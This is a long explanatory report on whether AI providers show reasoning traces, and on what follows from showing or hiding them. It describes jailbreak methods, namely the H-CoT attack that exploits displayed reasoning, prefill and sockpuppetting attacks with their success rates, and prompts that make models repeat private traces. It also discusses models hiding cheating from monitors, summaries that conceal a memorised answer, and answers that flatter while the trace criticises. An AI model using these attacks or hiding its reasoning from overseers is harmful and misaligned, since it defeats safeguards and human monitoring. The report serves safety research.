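Researchers sometimes compare models that have readable traces with models that don't. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested R1 on a task of discovering new elements by combining known ones, partly because its reasoning was visible. R1 came close to human performance but did worse than o1 and spent more attempts on combinations that failed. The readable traces therefore came from the weaker model, a common limitation of such research when the strongest models are closed.

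Other studies need the weights as well. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) examined the mechanisms behind reasoning in two of the smaller R1 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it runs, to make some behavior more or less likely. Researchers can't do this through an API that returns only text, even if the text includes the full reasoning. Published weights also make results easier to check because they stay the same, whereas a commercial provider can update a model in the middle of a study.

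### Debugging with the trace

Developers also use traces to find out why their software did something odd. The weather program in DeepSeek's guide, for example, prints the trace beside each tool call. The program asks about Hangzhou, then about tomorrow's weather in Guangzhou. For the second question, the model skips the date function and calls the weather function at once. From the tool calls alone, a developer couldn't tell whether the model had skipped the step by mistake. The trace includes a note that the date is already available from the earlier question. The developer can then see that the shortcut was reasonable but would go wrong if the second question came after midnight.

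A better clue in the same run is the model's remark in its trace that the result for Guangzhou is the same as for Hangzhou. The results match because the weather function is a stand-in that returns "Cloudy 7~13°C" for every city and every day. The model's answer passes on the forecast without mentioning the match. In a real application, the remark in the trace could alert a developer to a broken data source.

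This kind of debugging does not need a perfectly faithful trace, because the developer is only looking for a lead and can test it by changing the program. A short summary might have dropped the remark about the two cities.

### Harmful detail before a refusal

OpenAI's worry that a trace might contain what the answer withholds proved justified for R1. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, gave R1 harmful requests from four tests and had GPT-4o grade the trace and the answer separately by the same criteria. On most of the tests, a trace or answer counted as safe only if it contained nothing that would help with the request.

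| Test | Safe answers | Safe traces | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 51.6% | 48.5% | 3.1 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 7.4% | 4.8% | 2.6 |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 49.6% | 38.9% | 10.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 33.2% | 18.9% | 14.3 |

The difference is the smallest possible share of cases in which the answer was safe and the trace was not:

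P(safe answer, unsafe trace) ≥ P(safe answer) − P(safe trace)

For jailbreaks, R1 therefore wrote something harmful in its trace and kept it out of the answer in at least 14.3% of attempts.

Zhou and colleagues found two main patterns behind these cases. In the more serious one, R1 starts working on the request and reconsiders only later. When asked how to break into the United Nations' computer networks, it considers several methods, then notes that this is illegal and gives the user a one-sentence refusal. In the other pattern, R1 notices the problem early and looks for a harmless way to help. When asked how to get reworded articles past plagiarism checkers, it thinks about legitimate paraphrasing, and some of this general advice counts against the trace when its safety is rated. The safety rates combine both patterns, so they probably overstate the number of dangerous traces.

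R1's answers were a bigger problem than its traces. On the cyberattack test, 92.6% of the answers were unsafe, so hiding the traces would have protected almost nothing. Hiding a trace helps most when a model reliably refuses in its answers, because the trace may then be the only place where a user can find the harmful material. o3-mini, an OpenAI model from the same period, gave safe answers to 80.9% of the cyberattack requests, but the researchers could not grade its traces because they were hidden.

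R1's reasoning may also have contributed to the unsafe answers. R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't produce a reasoning trace, on the broad policy test, but worse on the cyberattack and code tests. Its unsafe answers were more detailed and more useful to someone with bad intentions. That harm comes from R1's greater ability, so it would remain if DeepSeek showed only answers.

### Private data in traces

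*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested models as personal assistants. In the main experiment, a model received an invented user's profile with 26 fields, such as age and health conditions, and had to decide whether to share one of them in a given situation. For example, a doctor may need the user's age, but a restaurant taking a booking doesn't. The model also had instructions to replace private values in its reasoning trace with placeholders. R1 used a placeholder in about 5% of its traces and at least one real value in about 49%. The other seven reasoning models used placeholders in roughly 1% of traces or fewer.

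The researchers labeled 100 leaking traces by hand to find out why they leaked. In about three-quarters of them, the model had simply recalled the value it was thinking about. For example, when asked whether to share the user's age, it wrote that the user was 34. The researchers compare this to trying not to picture a pink elephant when told not to.

Private data also spread from the trace to the answer. In one example, R1 uses the placeholder correctly, closes its trace and refuses to give the age. It then starts reasoning again in the answer and writes that the user is 41. About 6% of R1's answers contained reasoning of this kind. The researchers also got models to repeat their traces by adding a simple instruction to the prompt. On average, in 24.7% of cases this revealed at least one private field that a similar attack on the system prompt had not. Hiding the trace field in an API would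 not, by itself, prevent either kind of leak.

Longer traces made this conflict worse. The researchers forced three models to reason for longer by replacing the marker that ends the trace with a word such as "Wait". When the average reasoning allowance rose from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of answers that protected private data rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of traces that used private data also rose, by about 12 points.

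One possible fix is to remove private data from the trace before the model answers. The researchers let each model finish reasoning, replaced the private values in its trace with placeholders, and had it continue from the edited text. The share of appropriate information that the models provided fell by about 8 points on average, while privacy improved by about 3. R1, however, became slightly more useful, and its privacy score did not change. To use this fix, developers must be able to edit the trace as well as read it, which they can do when they run an open-weight model themselves.

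The problem has persisted in newer models. Otroshi Shahreza found that, depending on the model, 3% to 49% of complete replies contained protected data in the trace but not in the answer. Qwen3 8B leaked records in 55% of its answers with reasoning off and 42% with reasoning on, but with reasoning on, 65% of its replies leaked records in the trace, the answer or both. Instructing the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference for any of them. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model reproduced protected records in up to 32% of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data.

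How much harm this does depends on who reads the trace. A developer who put the data in the prompt learns nothing new from seeing it in the trace. The harm arises when the app shows the trace to a user who shouldn't have the data, or stores the trace in a log with weaker protection than the original records. A developer can prevent both by treating the trace as confidential, much as OpenAI recommends for gpt-oss.

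But a model can leak private information even when users can't see its trace. In one of Otroshi Shahreza's tests, a user asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis. Qwen3 32B, with reasoning on, refused for 75% of the people who had a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those who didn't. It looked up the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse, so a refusal hinted at the diagnosis. If half the people have such a diagnosis, a refusal raises the probability that a given person has one from 50% to 75%. Seeing the trace lets the researcher find the cause of the leak.

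### Attacks that learn from displayed reasoning

Many reasoning models decide in their trace whether a request is safe to answer, and an attacker who can read the trace can learn from it. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *H-CoT*, demonstrated this danger on o1, o3, R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an early reasoning model from Google. They disguised extremely dangerous requests as educational material, and o1 initially refused about 98% of them. When they used the model's displayed reasoning to undermine its safety check, o1's refusal rate fell below 2%.

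The attack probably works because text influences a model in much the same way regardless of who wrote it, so imitation reasoning from a user can pass for the model's own. Training can teach a model to distrust such text, but the model has to learn to distinguish it from its own reasoning.

The attack worked on o1 even though OpenAI displayed only summaries of its reasoning traces. An attacker may therefore need only a rough idea of how a model reasons about safety. This weakens the claim that a summary keeps the benefits of visible reasoning without its risks, at least for the models of early 2025. Complete traces would presumably help an attacker more, but there was little need for them with R1. Kuo and colleagues report that R1 and the Gemini model provided criminal strategies without any additional tricks. They also found that later updates to o1 made it considerably less safe, so the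 display was only one of several weaknesses.

### Whether showing traces leads providers to train them

OpenAI's argument for hiding traces includes a prediction that companies will be tempted to train any trace they display. R1 is an early test, and DeepSeek did train its traces. To stop R1 from mixing languages, the company added a reward for consistency:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

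An English trace of 2,000 words, 100 of them Chinese, would earn a reward of 0.95. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this reward slightly reduced the model's performance, and the company kept it because people prefer readable traces. This is fairly direct evidence for the prediction, since DeepSeek gave up some performance to make the traces look better. The reward may still have helped oversight, because a trace in one language is easier for a human monitor to follow.

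DeepSeek's safety reward is a more serious concern. The company trained a grading model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe, and this grader evaluated R1's trace along with its answer. Such a grader can teach a model to leave harmful sentences out of its trace, much as the penalty taught OpenAI's experimental model to cheat without writing about it. DeepSeek seems to have been aware of the general problem, since it based its helpfulness reward on only the final answer to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

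The safety reward doesn't seem to have cleaned up R1's traces very thoroughly. The traces were less safe than the answers on all four of Zhou and colleagues' tests, which would be hard to explain if DeepSeek had polished them for display. This may be partly because DeepSeek used its safety and helpfulness graders only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage. Training could still have removed subtler evidence that these tests don't measure, such as signs of an intention to cheat. Because DeepSeek published the whole R1 series, outside researchers can compare R1, whose traces the company graded, with R1-Zero, whose reasoning it left almost unconstrained.

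With gpt-oss, OpenAI published traces without training them directly, so a company can resist the temptation to do so. But OpenAI gave gpt-oss to developers, told them to filter the traces, and left them to handle any complaints. DeepSeek shows R1's traces to users in its own chat app, so anyone who dislikes them will blame DeepSeek. The pressure to tidy up traces may come mainly from showing them to the public under the company's own name. If so, a provider could give full traces to developers and researchers with less risk of distorting them.

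### Showing the trace and releasing the weights

R1 has both a visible trace and public weights, and their effects are easy to confuse. Kuo and colleagues' attack depends on displayed reasoning, since it worked on o1 and Gemini, whose weights were never public. Displayed reasoning is also what exposes users to harmful passages before a refusal and puts private data on their screens. A provider or developer can reduce these risks by filtering the trace or limiting who may read it, without changing the model. Rivals can also train their models on any trace they can read, whether or not the weights are public.

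Hiding a trace doesn't remove dangerous or private material from it, though. Panfilov and colleagues found both kinds in the hidden traces of commercial models. This material stays hidden only as long as the provider's protection works.

Publishing the weights creates different risks. OpenAI warns that determined attackers can retrain an open-weight model to ignore its refusals, and that the company cannot then add safeguards or take the model back. To estimate the danger, OpenAI trained its own version of the larger gpt-oss model to comply with unsafe requests and improved its skills in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version did not reach its "High" risk level in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the retrained version. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also write the beginning of its reasoning trace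 to keep it from refusing.

An attacker with these options gains little from a harmful passage in the trace, because someone who can remove a model's refusals doesn't need to search its reasoning for harmful content missing from its answers. The visible trace matters more for people who use the model through an app or API, where they can't change the weights and someone else chooses what they see.

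Open weights also help with privacy, because an organization that runs a model on its own computers can keep both its records and the reasoning traces that discuss them in-house. OpenAI mentions health care as a field where open models could be especially useful for this reason.

A company can also reverse a decision to show reasoning traces, but not a decision to release weights. Marjanović and colleagues note that in the spring of 2025 Google let users read Gemini 2.5's reasoning while keeping the model's weights private. A provider in that position can stop showing traces at any time. If DeepSeek removed the trace from its API, everyone who had downloaded R1 could still read its reasoning.

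## How Claude and Gemini moved from full reasoning to summaries

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Google both let people read the full reasoning traces of models whose weights they kept private. That May, both companies switched to summaries in the same week. Most Claude models now return no readable reasoning unless the developer asks for it, and then they return a summary. Gemini's API works much the same way.

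### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its visible trace

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025, a month after DeepSeek-R1. It was the first Claude model that could write a reasoning trace before answering, and Anthropic showed the trace to developers and to paying users of its chat app. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) gives three reasons for showing it. People could check an answer more easily if they saw how the model had reached it. Anthropic's alignment researchers had also looked for deception by comparing a model's reasoning with what it told the user. Some of the staff also found the traces fascinating because Claude's way of working through a problem seemed so close to their own.

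The company also had several doubts. It had not trained the trace to have Claude's usual character, because it wanted the model to be free to think whatever it needed to reach the answer, so users would see text that was colder than Claude's answers and sometimes wrong. Anthropic's research also suggested that models "very often" act on factors they don't mention in their traces, so the company could not rely on traces to make a strong case that its models were safe. Attackers might study the traces to design better jailbreaks. More speculatively, a model that learned during training that people would read its trace might start to hide some of its thoughts.

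Anthropic expected the risks of jailbreaks and hidden thoughts to grow as its models improved. It called the visible trace a "research preview" and said it would reconsider whether to show it in future releases. In a footnote, it suggested a compromise in which a model would keep its thoughts private by default but always answer truthfully when asked about them. Anthropic has since taken a different approach, and several current Claude models may refuse to reveal their reasoning in the answer when asked.

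Anthropic did hide some passages of Claude 3.7's reasoning. If part of a trace contained potentially harmful material on subjects such as cyberattacks or dangerous weapons, the company encrypted that part, and the user saw a message that the rest of the thought process was not available. The model could still reason about the subject, which might be necessary to write a harmless answer. The API returned the encrypted passage as a "redacted thinking" block.

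OpenAI could have used this kind of filter for o1. Anthropic wanted the filter to act rarely, and only where the potential for harm was high. Its post has no figures on how often the filter acted or how much it missed.

Claude 3.7 is a second test, after R1, of the prediction that companies will train any reasoning trace they display. Anthropic showed the trace in its own app under its own name and expected some users to find it frustrating, but still chose not to give it Claude's character training. The test was short because the next Claude models, released three months later, showed summaries instead.

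### Summaries from Claude 4 onward

The change looked small at first. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, a smaller model would condense long traces from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. This would happen only about 5% of the time, because most traces were short enough to display in full. Customers who wanted the full original text could ask the sales team about a new "Developer Mode".

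The announcement doesn't explain why Anthropic made the change. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025), the company said it wanted to "preserve visibility for users while better securing our models". Its documentation mentions "preventing misuse", without saying what kind. TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s new Claude 4 AI models can reason over many steps* reported that a draft of the announcement also referred to Anthropic's "competitive advantages", a phrase missing from the published version. Anthropic may therefore have counted rivals training on its traces as misuse, along with attackers looking for jailbreaks.

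Anthropic then made the policy stricter. In October 2025, it was still returning the full trace for Claude 3.7, and customers who, in rare cases, needed full traces from Claude 4 models could contact its sales team. The current documentation says that the visible text is "never the raw chain of thought" and that no display setting returns the raw version. The table of supported models no longer includes Claude 3.7. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* explains that Claude 4 models return the full reasoning in encrypted form. Encryption, which applied only to harmful passages in Claude 3.7, therefore now covers the whole trace. Anthropic still uses redacted blocks, which contain no readable text, for reasoning it withholds on safety grounds.

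The separate model that writes the summaries shows them while Claude is still reasoning, so it must write the early parts before it can know which ideas Claude will abandon. For models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the first few lines of the summary are more detailed than the rest, which helps developers improve their prompts. With Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, the summarizer starts at the first token, so there is no detailed opening. Developers have paid for the full trace throughout, which Willison called "frustrating" when Claude 4 came out.

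### What developers can choose to see

A developer who uses Claude today can choose among three display settings.

| Setting | Reasoning | Progress updates between tool calls | Default on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "summarized" | Summary | Summary, which looks the same as a reasoning summary | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier |
| "omitted" | Empty | Empty | Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Mythos Preview and all Claude 5 models |
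| "updates" (in beta) | Empty | Summary | No model |

"Omitted" is the default on 14 of the 19 models Anthropic lists. The company recommends it for apps that don't show reasoning to users, because the answer starts to arrive sooner when the server doesn't send reasoning text first. But if a developer keeps this default, nobody outside Anthropic reads even a summary of the model's reasoning.

The "updates" setting is meant for agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools. Before a tool call, some recent Claude models can write a note about what they have just found and what they will do next. In Anthropic's example, a user asks why a login test fails after an hour. The reasoning field stays empty, but the developer receives two short sentences: the program never refreshes an expired login token, and the model is about to edit a file to fix this. These sentences summarize a longer note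 that goes back to the model in encrypted form.

A progress update is more like an answer than a reasoning trace. The model writes it for the person watching, so it may leave out anything it would leave out of an answer, such as a plan to rig a test. The models also write fewer updates at high effort settings and in long chains of tool calls, when a person would probably most want to know what the agent is doing.

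### Gemini's summaries and the developers' complaints

Before May 2025, Google had removed Gemini's reasoning traces from its API but kept them in AI Studio, a website where developers try out Gemini models, because they were useful for development. At its I/O conference that month, Google replaced the traces in AI Studio with summaries and began returning summaries through the API. API users could see some of the reasoning again, but AI Studio users could no longer see most of it.

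AI Studio users were furious. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one wrote that they had been "bragging" that Google was the only company willing to show its models' reasoning. DeepSeek and Anthropic were doing it too, but the comment shows that the feature had won Google some goodwill. VentureBeat quoted another developer who now had to guess why the model had failed and was stuck in "repetitive loops trying to fix things".

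The developer in *Massive Regression* had used the trace to find and correct Gemini's misunderstandings, but had also noticed that it was more honest than the answer. The trace contained criticism of the developer's work, while the answer contained only praise and avoided the problem. Anthropic's researchers had looked for the same kind of contradiction in their own models. A summary preserves this contradiction only if the summarizer keeps the criticism.

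Google conceded in *Massive Regression* that its summaries lacked the depth developers needed for debugging. Some developers suspected that the model's performance had also got worse, but Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, told them that the change was "purely cosmetic" and did not affect it. He also said that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app. But he accepted that some uses required the original traces, and called their return to AI Studio "something we can explore". He could imagine access to them eventually becoming a "critical requirement" for all AI systems, because models were doing more of their work, including tool calls, while they reasoned.

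More than a year later, the readable form of reasoning in Google's documentation is still the summary, which developers have to switch on. The newer Interactions API has the settings "auto" and "none" for this. Even with summaries on, the field can be empty, and Google's *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese version of the guide, tells developers to write code that can handle this. The Korean version, Google's *Gemini가 생각 중*, adds that the encrypted signature, which only Google's own systems can read, is always present, even when the model has hardly reasoned.

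### A remembered answer and a tidy derivation

Outsiders can't normally compare a commercial model's summary with its trace. In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues briefly did so by exploiting a flaw in the encrypted blocks that the providers have since fixed. One of their examples is a geometry problem from AIME 2025 about a pentagon ABCDE with sides AB = 14, BC = 7, CD = 24, DE = 13 and EA = 26, and angles of 60° at B and E. The task is to find the smallest possible sum of the distances from a point to the five corners. This sum has the form m + n√p, and the required answer is m + n + p.

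The summary that Anthropic's API returned for Claude Opus 4.8 looks like the start of a careful solution. It uses the law of cosines to find the length of AC,

AC² = 14² + 7² − 2 × 14 × 7 × cos 60° = 147

and finds AD² = 507 in the same way. It notes that two of the triangles have right angles, calls this structure the key to the problem, and moves on to setting up coordinates.

Unlike the summary, the recovered trace begins with Opus 4.8 identifying a known AIME problem and writing down the correct answer, 60. It then works out AC and AD, as in the summary, but repeatedly stops to try to recall more. It attributes the problem to the 2019 competition, considers 387 as the answer, rejects it, and returns to it.

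The calculations in the summary are genuine, but the summary omits that the model had an answer before it did any of them. AI companies and researchers use competition problems to measure how well models reason. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that Opus 4.8 can solve a difficult geometry problem, but after reading the trace they would suspect that the model had seen the problem during training. In that case, a correct answer is weak evidence of ability.

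On another AIME problem, about the area of a region in a plane, Opus 4.8 wrote 225√3/2 with a question mark after it, then dropped that guess and calculated the correct area, 507√3. The summary states the abandoned guess as fact and gives the correct area two sentences later. A summarizer that writes while the model is still reasoning could easily make this mistake.

OpenAI's summaries can go wrong too. GPT-5.6 Sol had to find the probability that a random pairing of twelve letters has a certain property. In its trace, the model counts 1,920 favorable pairings out of 10,395, reduces the fraction to 128/693, and ends with a few remarks about how to present the answer. The summary covers only those remarks and includes no mathematics. Its last line is about it being time to dive into the task, although the model had already solved the problem.

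### Traces that are hard to read

Some of the recovered traces are barely readable. In one, GPT-5 works through an obscure chemistry topic in clipped, repetitive English that begins "We need need comply". In another, a GPT model tries to repair a small operating system. Many of its sentences break off, and words such as "marinade" and "overshadow" appear for no apparent reason. Some lines, such as "Ok lighten restful", seem to mean nothing. Panfilov and colleagues found this kind of text more often in GPT models than in Claude or Gemini.

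They worry that summaries "launder" such reasoning. In the letter problem, for example, the trace is terse and disjointed, but the summary is fluent. A fluent summary can hide that a model's reasoning has become hard to monitor, which may be the most important thing for an overseer to know.

Readers do mistake summaries for full reasoning. In *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, a 2026 forum post, a user had heard that the reasoning of OpenAI's models was turning into gibberish. Claude's reasoning seemed complete and perfectly legible, so the user wondered whether Claude was a different kind of model. Someone replied that a summarizer had probably written the text. The user's question was sensible, but readers can't answer it from a summary.

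### How often summaries mislead

These are selected examples, and nobody has published how often summaries misrepresent traces. Panfilov and colleagues found the problem by accident while reading the traces they had recovered. They report a "considerable number" of unfaithful summaries but don't give a total.

They did make one small count, using AIME 2025 traces whose recovered length was within 5% of the length the API reported. This left 18 traces from Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Two AI tools searched for suspicious cases, and the researchers then checked all 33 pairs of traces and summaries by hand. In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model wrote down the answer before deriving it. Eight of the nine summaries also reported the answer before the derivation. The ninth opens with the answer too, but it replaces the model's "Let me verify by computing" with "Let me set up coordinates",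 which makes the check look like an independent derivation.

On this count, Anthropic's summarizer did fairly well. The pentagon summary, which doesn't open with the answer, matches none of the nine, so it probably comes from outside this group and may be less typical than it looks. But with only nine cases, one failure would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.3% to 48% (95% confidence interval), if they were a random sample. They are also all competition problems, and for safety it matters more whether a summary mentions that an agent considered cheating or deceiving its user.

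The summaries also can't be checked against a ground truth, because the recovered traces are transcriptions by other, mostly weaker, models, and the researchers can't rule out errors in them. A matching length suggests that little is missing, but it doesn't guarantee that every phrase is right. This matters for the ninth case, which depends on a single phrase. The pentagon example is more robust, because a transcription error is unlikely to produce a whole series of attempts to remember an answer.

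The researchers also found that Claude's traces on programming problems were about five times as long as the summaries. At that ratio, the 2,000-token trace in the cooking example would have a summary of about 400 tokens, rather than the 100 assumed there. Reasoning models repeat themselves a lot, so a summary one-fifth as long can keep more than a fifth of the useful content. But an important remark may take up very few tokens and be easy to drop.

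A larger comparison of commercial summaries with their traces does not seem to exist. In 2025, Asimov's Addendum pointed out that outsiders had few tools for one, and this is still true now that the providers have closed the flaw. The providers themselves have both texts. OpenAI, for example, could repeat its monitorability tests with a monitor that reads summaries instead of traces:

loss from summarizing = score with the trace − score with the summary

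The monitor in the earlier example scores 0.72 by catching 90% of cheats and clearing 80% of honest attempts. If it caught only 70% of cheats from the summaries and still cleared 80% of honest attempts, it would score 0.56, a loss of 0.16. Outsiders could run a similar test with an open-weight model and their own summarizer, but the result might not apply to the summarizers that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use.

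Even a perfect summarizer can't restore what an unfaithful trace leaves out, and Anthropic warned in 2025 that a model might even hide some of its reasoning actively. A factor has to survive both steps to reach the reader:

P(factor appears in summary) = P(factor appears in trace) × P(summary keeps it)

If a model mentions a decisive hint in half of its reasoning traces and the summarizer keeps 90% of those mentions, the hint will appear in only 45% of the summaries.

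### The case for summaries

One advantage of summaries is that people can read them. Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor of AI at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of the volume of text in a raw trace, and that R1 produces 30 pages of "pseudo-English" for a simple planning problem. In an experiment he cites, models trained on false traces with correct results learned to solve problems as well as models trained on good traces, so he doubts that traces are a reliable guide to how a model works. He expects summaries to be easier to understand, but warns that they may resemble his own explanations to students. After solving a problem with many false starts, he may explain it in whatever way helps students most, rather than describe how he found the solution.

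Summaries are easier to read, which is a good reason to show them in a chat app. It is a weaker reason to withhold the full trace from developers, who asked Google for it because they wanted to see the model's false starts. Speed doesn't settle the question either, because the summarizer adds little delay and the setting that saves time returns no reasoning at all.

Safety is a better argument for summaries. Panfilov and colleagues recovered a reasoning trace in which Opus 4.8 went through the weaknesses that make certain cars easy to steal, but its answer only gave advice to manufacturers. They see some benefit in letting a model consider such material without passing it on. A summary can leave out the dangerous details and still show the user roughly how the model approached the question. An attacker would also have less text to study, although the attack on o1 in early 2025 worked with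 displayed summaries.

But Anthropic had already dealt with harmful passages in Claude 3.7's reasoning by encrypting them and showing the rest. That filter may have missed too much, or Anthropic may have judged it too risky for the more capable Claude 4 models, but the company has not published evidence of either. Without such evidence, the risk of revealing harmful detail explains why a provider would hide some passages on dangerous subjects, but not why Anthropic summarizes Claude's reasoning about a greatest common divisor, an example in its own documentation. Protection against rivals does explain that, because a competitor can learn from ordinary mathematics and programming traces as well as from dangerous ones.

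## Claude's prefill feature and its removal

Prefill lets a developer write the opening words of Claude's reply. Anthropic had already limited what developers could read by summarizing Claude's reasoning, and in February 2026 it began removing prefill as well, starting with Claude Opus 4.6. That model and those released since reject requests that use prefill, while older Claude models still accept them.

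### What developers used prefill for

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recommends prefill for fixed formats, for skipping introductions and for keeping the model in a role. In an example from a later version of the guide, a developer gives Claude a product description for a small smart-home device and asks for the product's name, size, price and color as JSON, a text format that programs can read. Without prefill, Claude introduces the data with a sentence and ends with a paragraph about why JSON is useful, so a program that expects only JSON can't process the reply. If the developer prefills an opening brace, the character that starts every JSON object, Claude continues with the product's name and stops after the closing brace.

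In the guide's role-play example, a user has been talking to Claude as Sherlock Holmes for 50 turns and asks about a photograph of a muddy shoe. Claude starts its reply with "As an AI assistant", but when the developer assigns the role and prefills Holmes's name in brackets, Claude stays in character and deduces that the shoe's owner is a doctor from Whitechapel.

Developers also used prefill to sort text into categories, resume interrupted replies, repeat important instructions in long conversations, and get past unnecessary refusals. This last use is hard to separate from misuse, because the same words can also get a model past necessary refusals.

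Prefill never worked with extended thinking, Anthropic's name for the mode in which Claude writes a reasoning trace, so developers could put words into Claude's answer but not into its reasoning. A likely reason is that a reasoning model's turn starts with its trace, and the developer's words would have had to go into the trace or replace it.

### The removal and Anthropic's reasons

According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the Claude 4.6 models, Claude Mythos Preview and later models return an error if a request ends with a partial reply. The company says this is because its models have become intelligent enough, and good enough at following instructions, that "most use cases of prefill no longer require it".

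Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 announces the change and calls prefill "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models", but doesn't say outright that misuse was the reason for it. Misuse is still the more likely motive. The explanation in the documentation shows why Anthropic could remove prefill with little disruption to customers, but not why it would go to the trouble, since a harmless feature that few people needed could have stayed.

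Outside researchers had already used prefill to jailbreak models. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) reports that Andriushchenko and colleagues jailbroke the whole Claude family of the time by combining prefill with an automated search for effective wording. Li and colleagues reported success rates above 99% on several leading models, including closed ones that accepted prefill.

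The removal also affected software that may never have used prefill on purpose. In *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity reported that Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 worked for a while, then failed with the prefill error after consuming 130 credits. The user suspected the tool had left one of Claude's messages at the end of the conversation, which the API treats as a prefill.

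Several APIs still accept prefill. Anthropic allows it on models older than Claude 4.6, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis report that vLLM and several model-hosting companies also accept it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use prefill without asking a provider.

Prefill only ever worked with reasoning off, so it could not have worked on some of Anthropic's newest models even without the ban. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, for example, says that developers can't turn off that model's reasoning. Reasoning is optional on Opus 4.6, so there the ban removed a feature developers could otherwise have used.

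### Why a few opening words change the answer

The probability of a whole reply is a product with one factor for each token. Prefill fixes the first k tokens, so the model no longer has to choose them and their factors drop out. With c again for the text the model received, the probability of the rest is

P(xₖ₊₁, …, xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₖ) = P(xₖ₊₁ | c, x₁, …, xₖ) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model agrees at the start of its reply to a harmful request once in 1,000 attempts, and gives a harmful answer 90% of the time after agreeing. Without prefill, the chance of a harmful answer that begins this way is 0.001 × 0.9, or about 1 in 1,100. If an attacker prefills the agreement, the chance rises to 90%, because the attacker has skipped the point at which the model usually refuses.

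Prefill attacks work this well only if refusal depends mainly on the opening words of the reply. Qi and colleagues found that it does in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025). *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) summarizes their result as "shallow" safety training, in which the first few tokens of the reply determine whether the model refuses, and attacks that get past them succeed. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) give a plausible cause in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. Safety training often teaches a model to produce words of refusal immediately after a harmful request, and those words become less likely when the reply already begins with agreement.

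A toy calculation shows how much a model would gain from being able to change its mind later. Assume that a model that has begun to comply turns back with the same probability h at every token. The probability that it never turns back over n tokens is then

P(never turns back) = (1 − h)ⁿ

| Chance of turning back at each token (h) | Never turns back in 100 tokens | Never turns back in 500 tokens |
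|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |

If h were 1%, almost no harmful answer would reach 500 tokens, though the model might write something dangerous before stopping. Real models don't have a constant h, but the calculation shows that even a weak tendency to stop can cut most long answers short if it lasts.

### Success rates on open-weight models

Struppek and colleagues at the research institute FAR.AI tested 50 open-weight models from six providers. Their main test used 179 plainly harmful requests, focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request they prepared 23 kinds of prefill in five versions each, or 115 prefills in total. An attack counted as successful only if two grading models both rated the answer harmful and one of them also rated it highly useful. For comparison, the researchers also sent each request 115 times without prefill.

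Among six recent large models, the best single kind of prefill succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for four others, including Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss. Qwen3-Next Thinking was more resistant. When the attacker could try every prefill, success approached 100% for nearly all the models and reached 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. For these higher figures, a request counted as a success if at least one of 115 attempts worked, so they apply to a persistent attacker. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

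Prefill made less difference to models that were already easy to misuse. Even without prefill, an updated DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer at least once to 83% of the requests. Kimi K2 Thinking had one of the highest refusal rates without prefill, so prefill could increase its harmful answers much more.

The success rate depended heavily on the content of the prefill. Across the six models, a generic expression of agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average, while the most effective of the 23 kinds of prefill succeeded on 73.7%. A company that tests its model only with a generic agreement could therefore conclude that the model is much safer than it is.

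In the July revision of their January 2026 paper, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis report the same sensitivity in three smaller models. They ran 100 harmful requests with three simple prefills that differed mainly in formatting, and counted a request as a success if any of the three worked. The success rate was 22% for Gemma 7B, 90% for Llama 3.1 8B and 99% for Qwen3 8B. For Qwen, a small formatting change alone raised the rate from 61% to 98%.

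Without an attack, all three models refused more than 93% of the requests. Qwen complied least often but was the most vulnerable to prefill, so a high refusal rate without an attack is a poor guide to how a model will behave once an attacker has written the start of its reply. Gemma often began a harmful answer, then stopped and refused, sometimes so abruptly that the reply made little sense. Qwen seemed to do this least. In the toy calculation, Gemma has a higher h.

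The paper also introduces the attack it is named after, in which a computer searches for one string of text to place in the model's turn for all requests, instead of a new prefill for each. This attack succeeded 31% of the time on Gemma, more often than the simple prefills, but it did worse than them on Llama and Qwen and needed far more computing time. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis conclude that the simple prefills, which take almost no computing time, are the more urgent threat.

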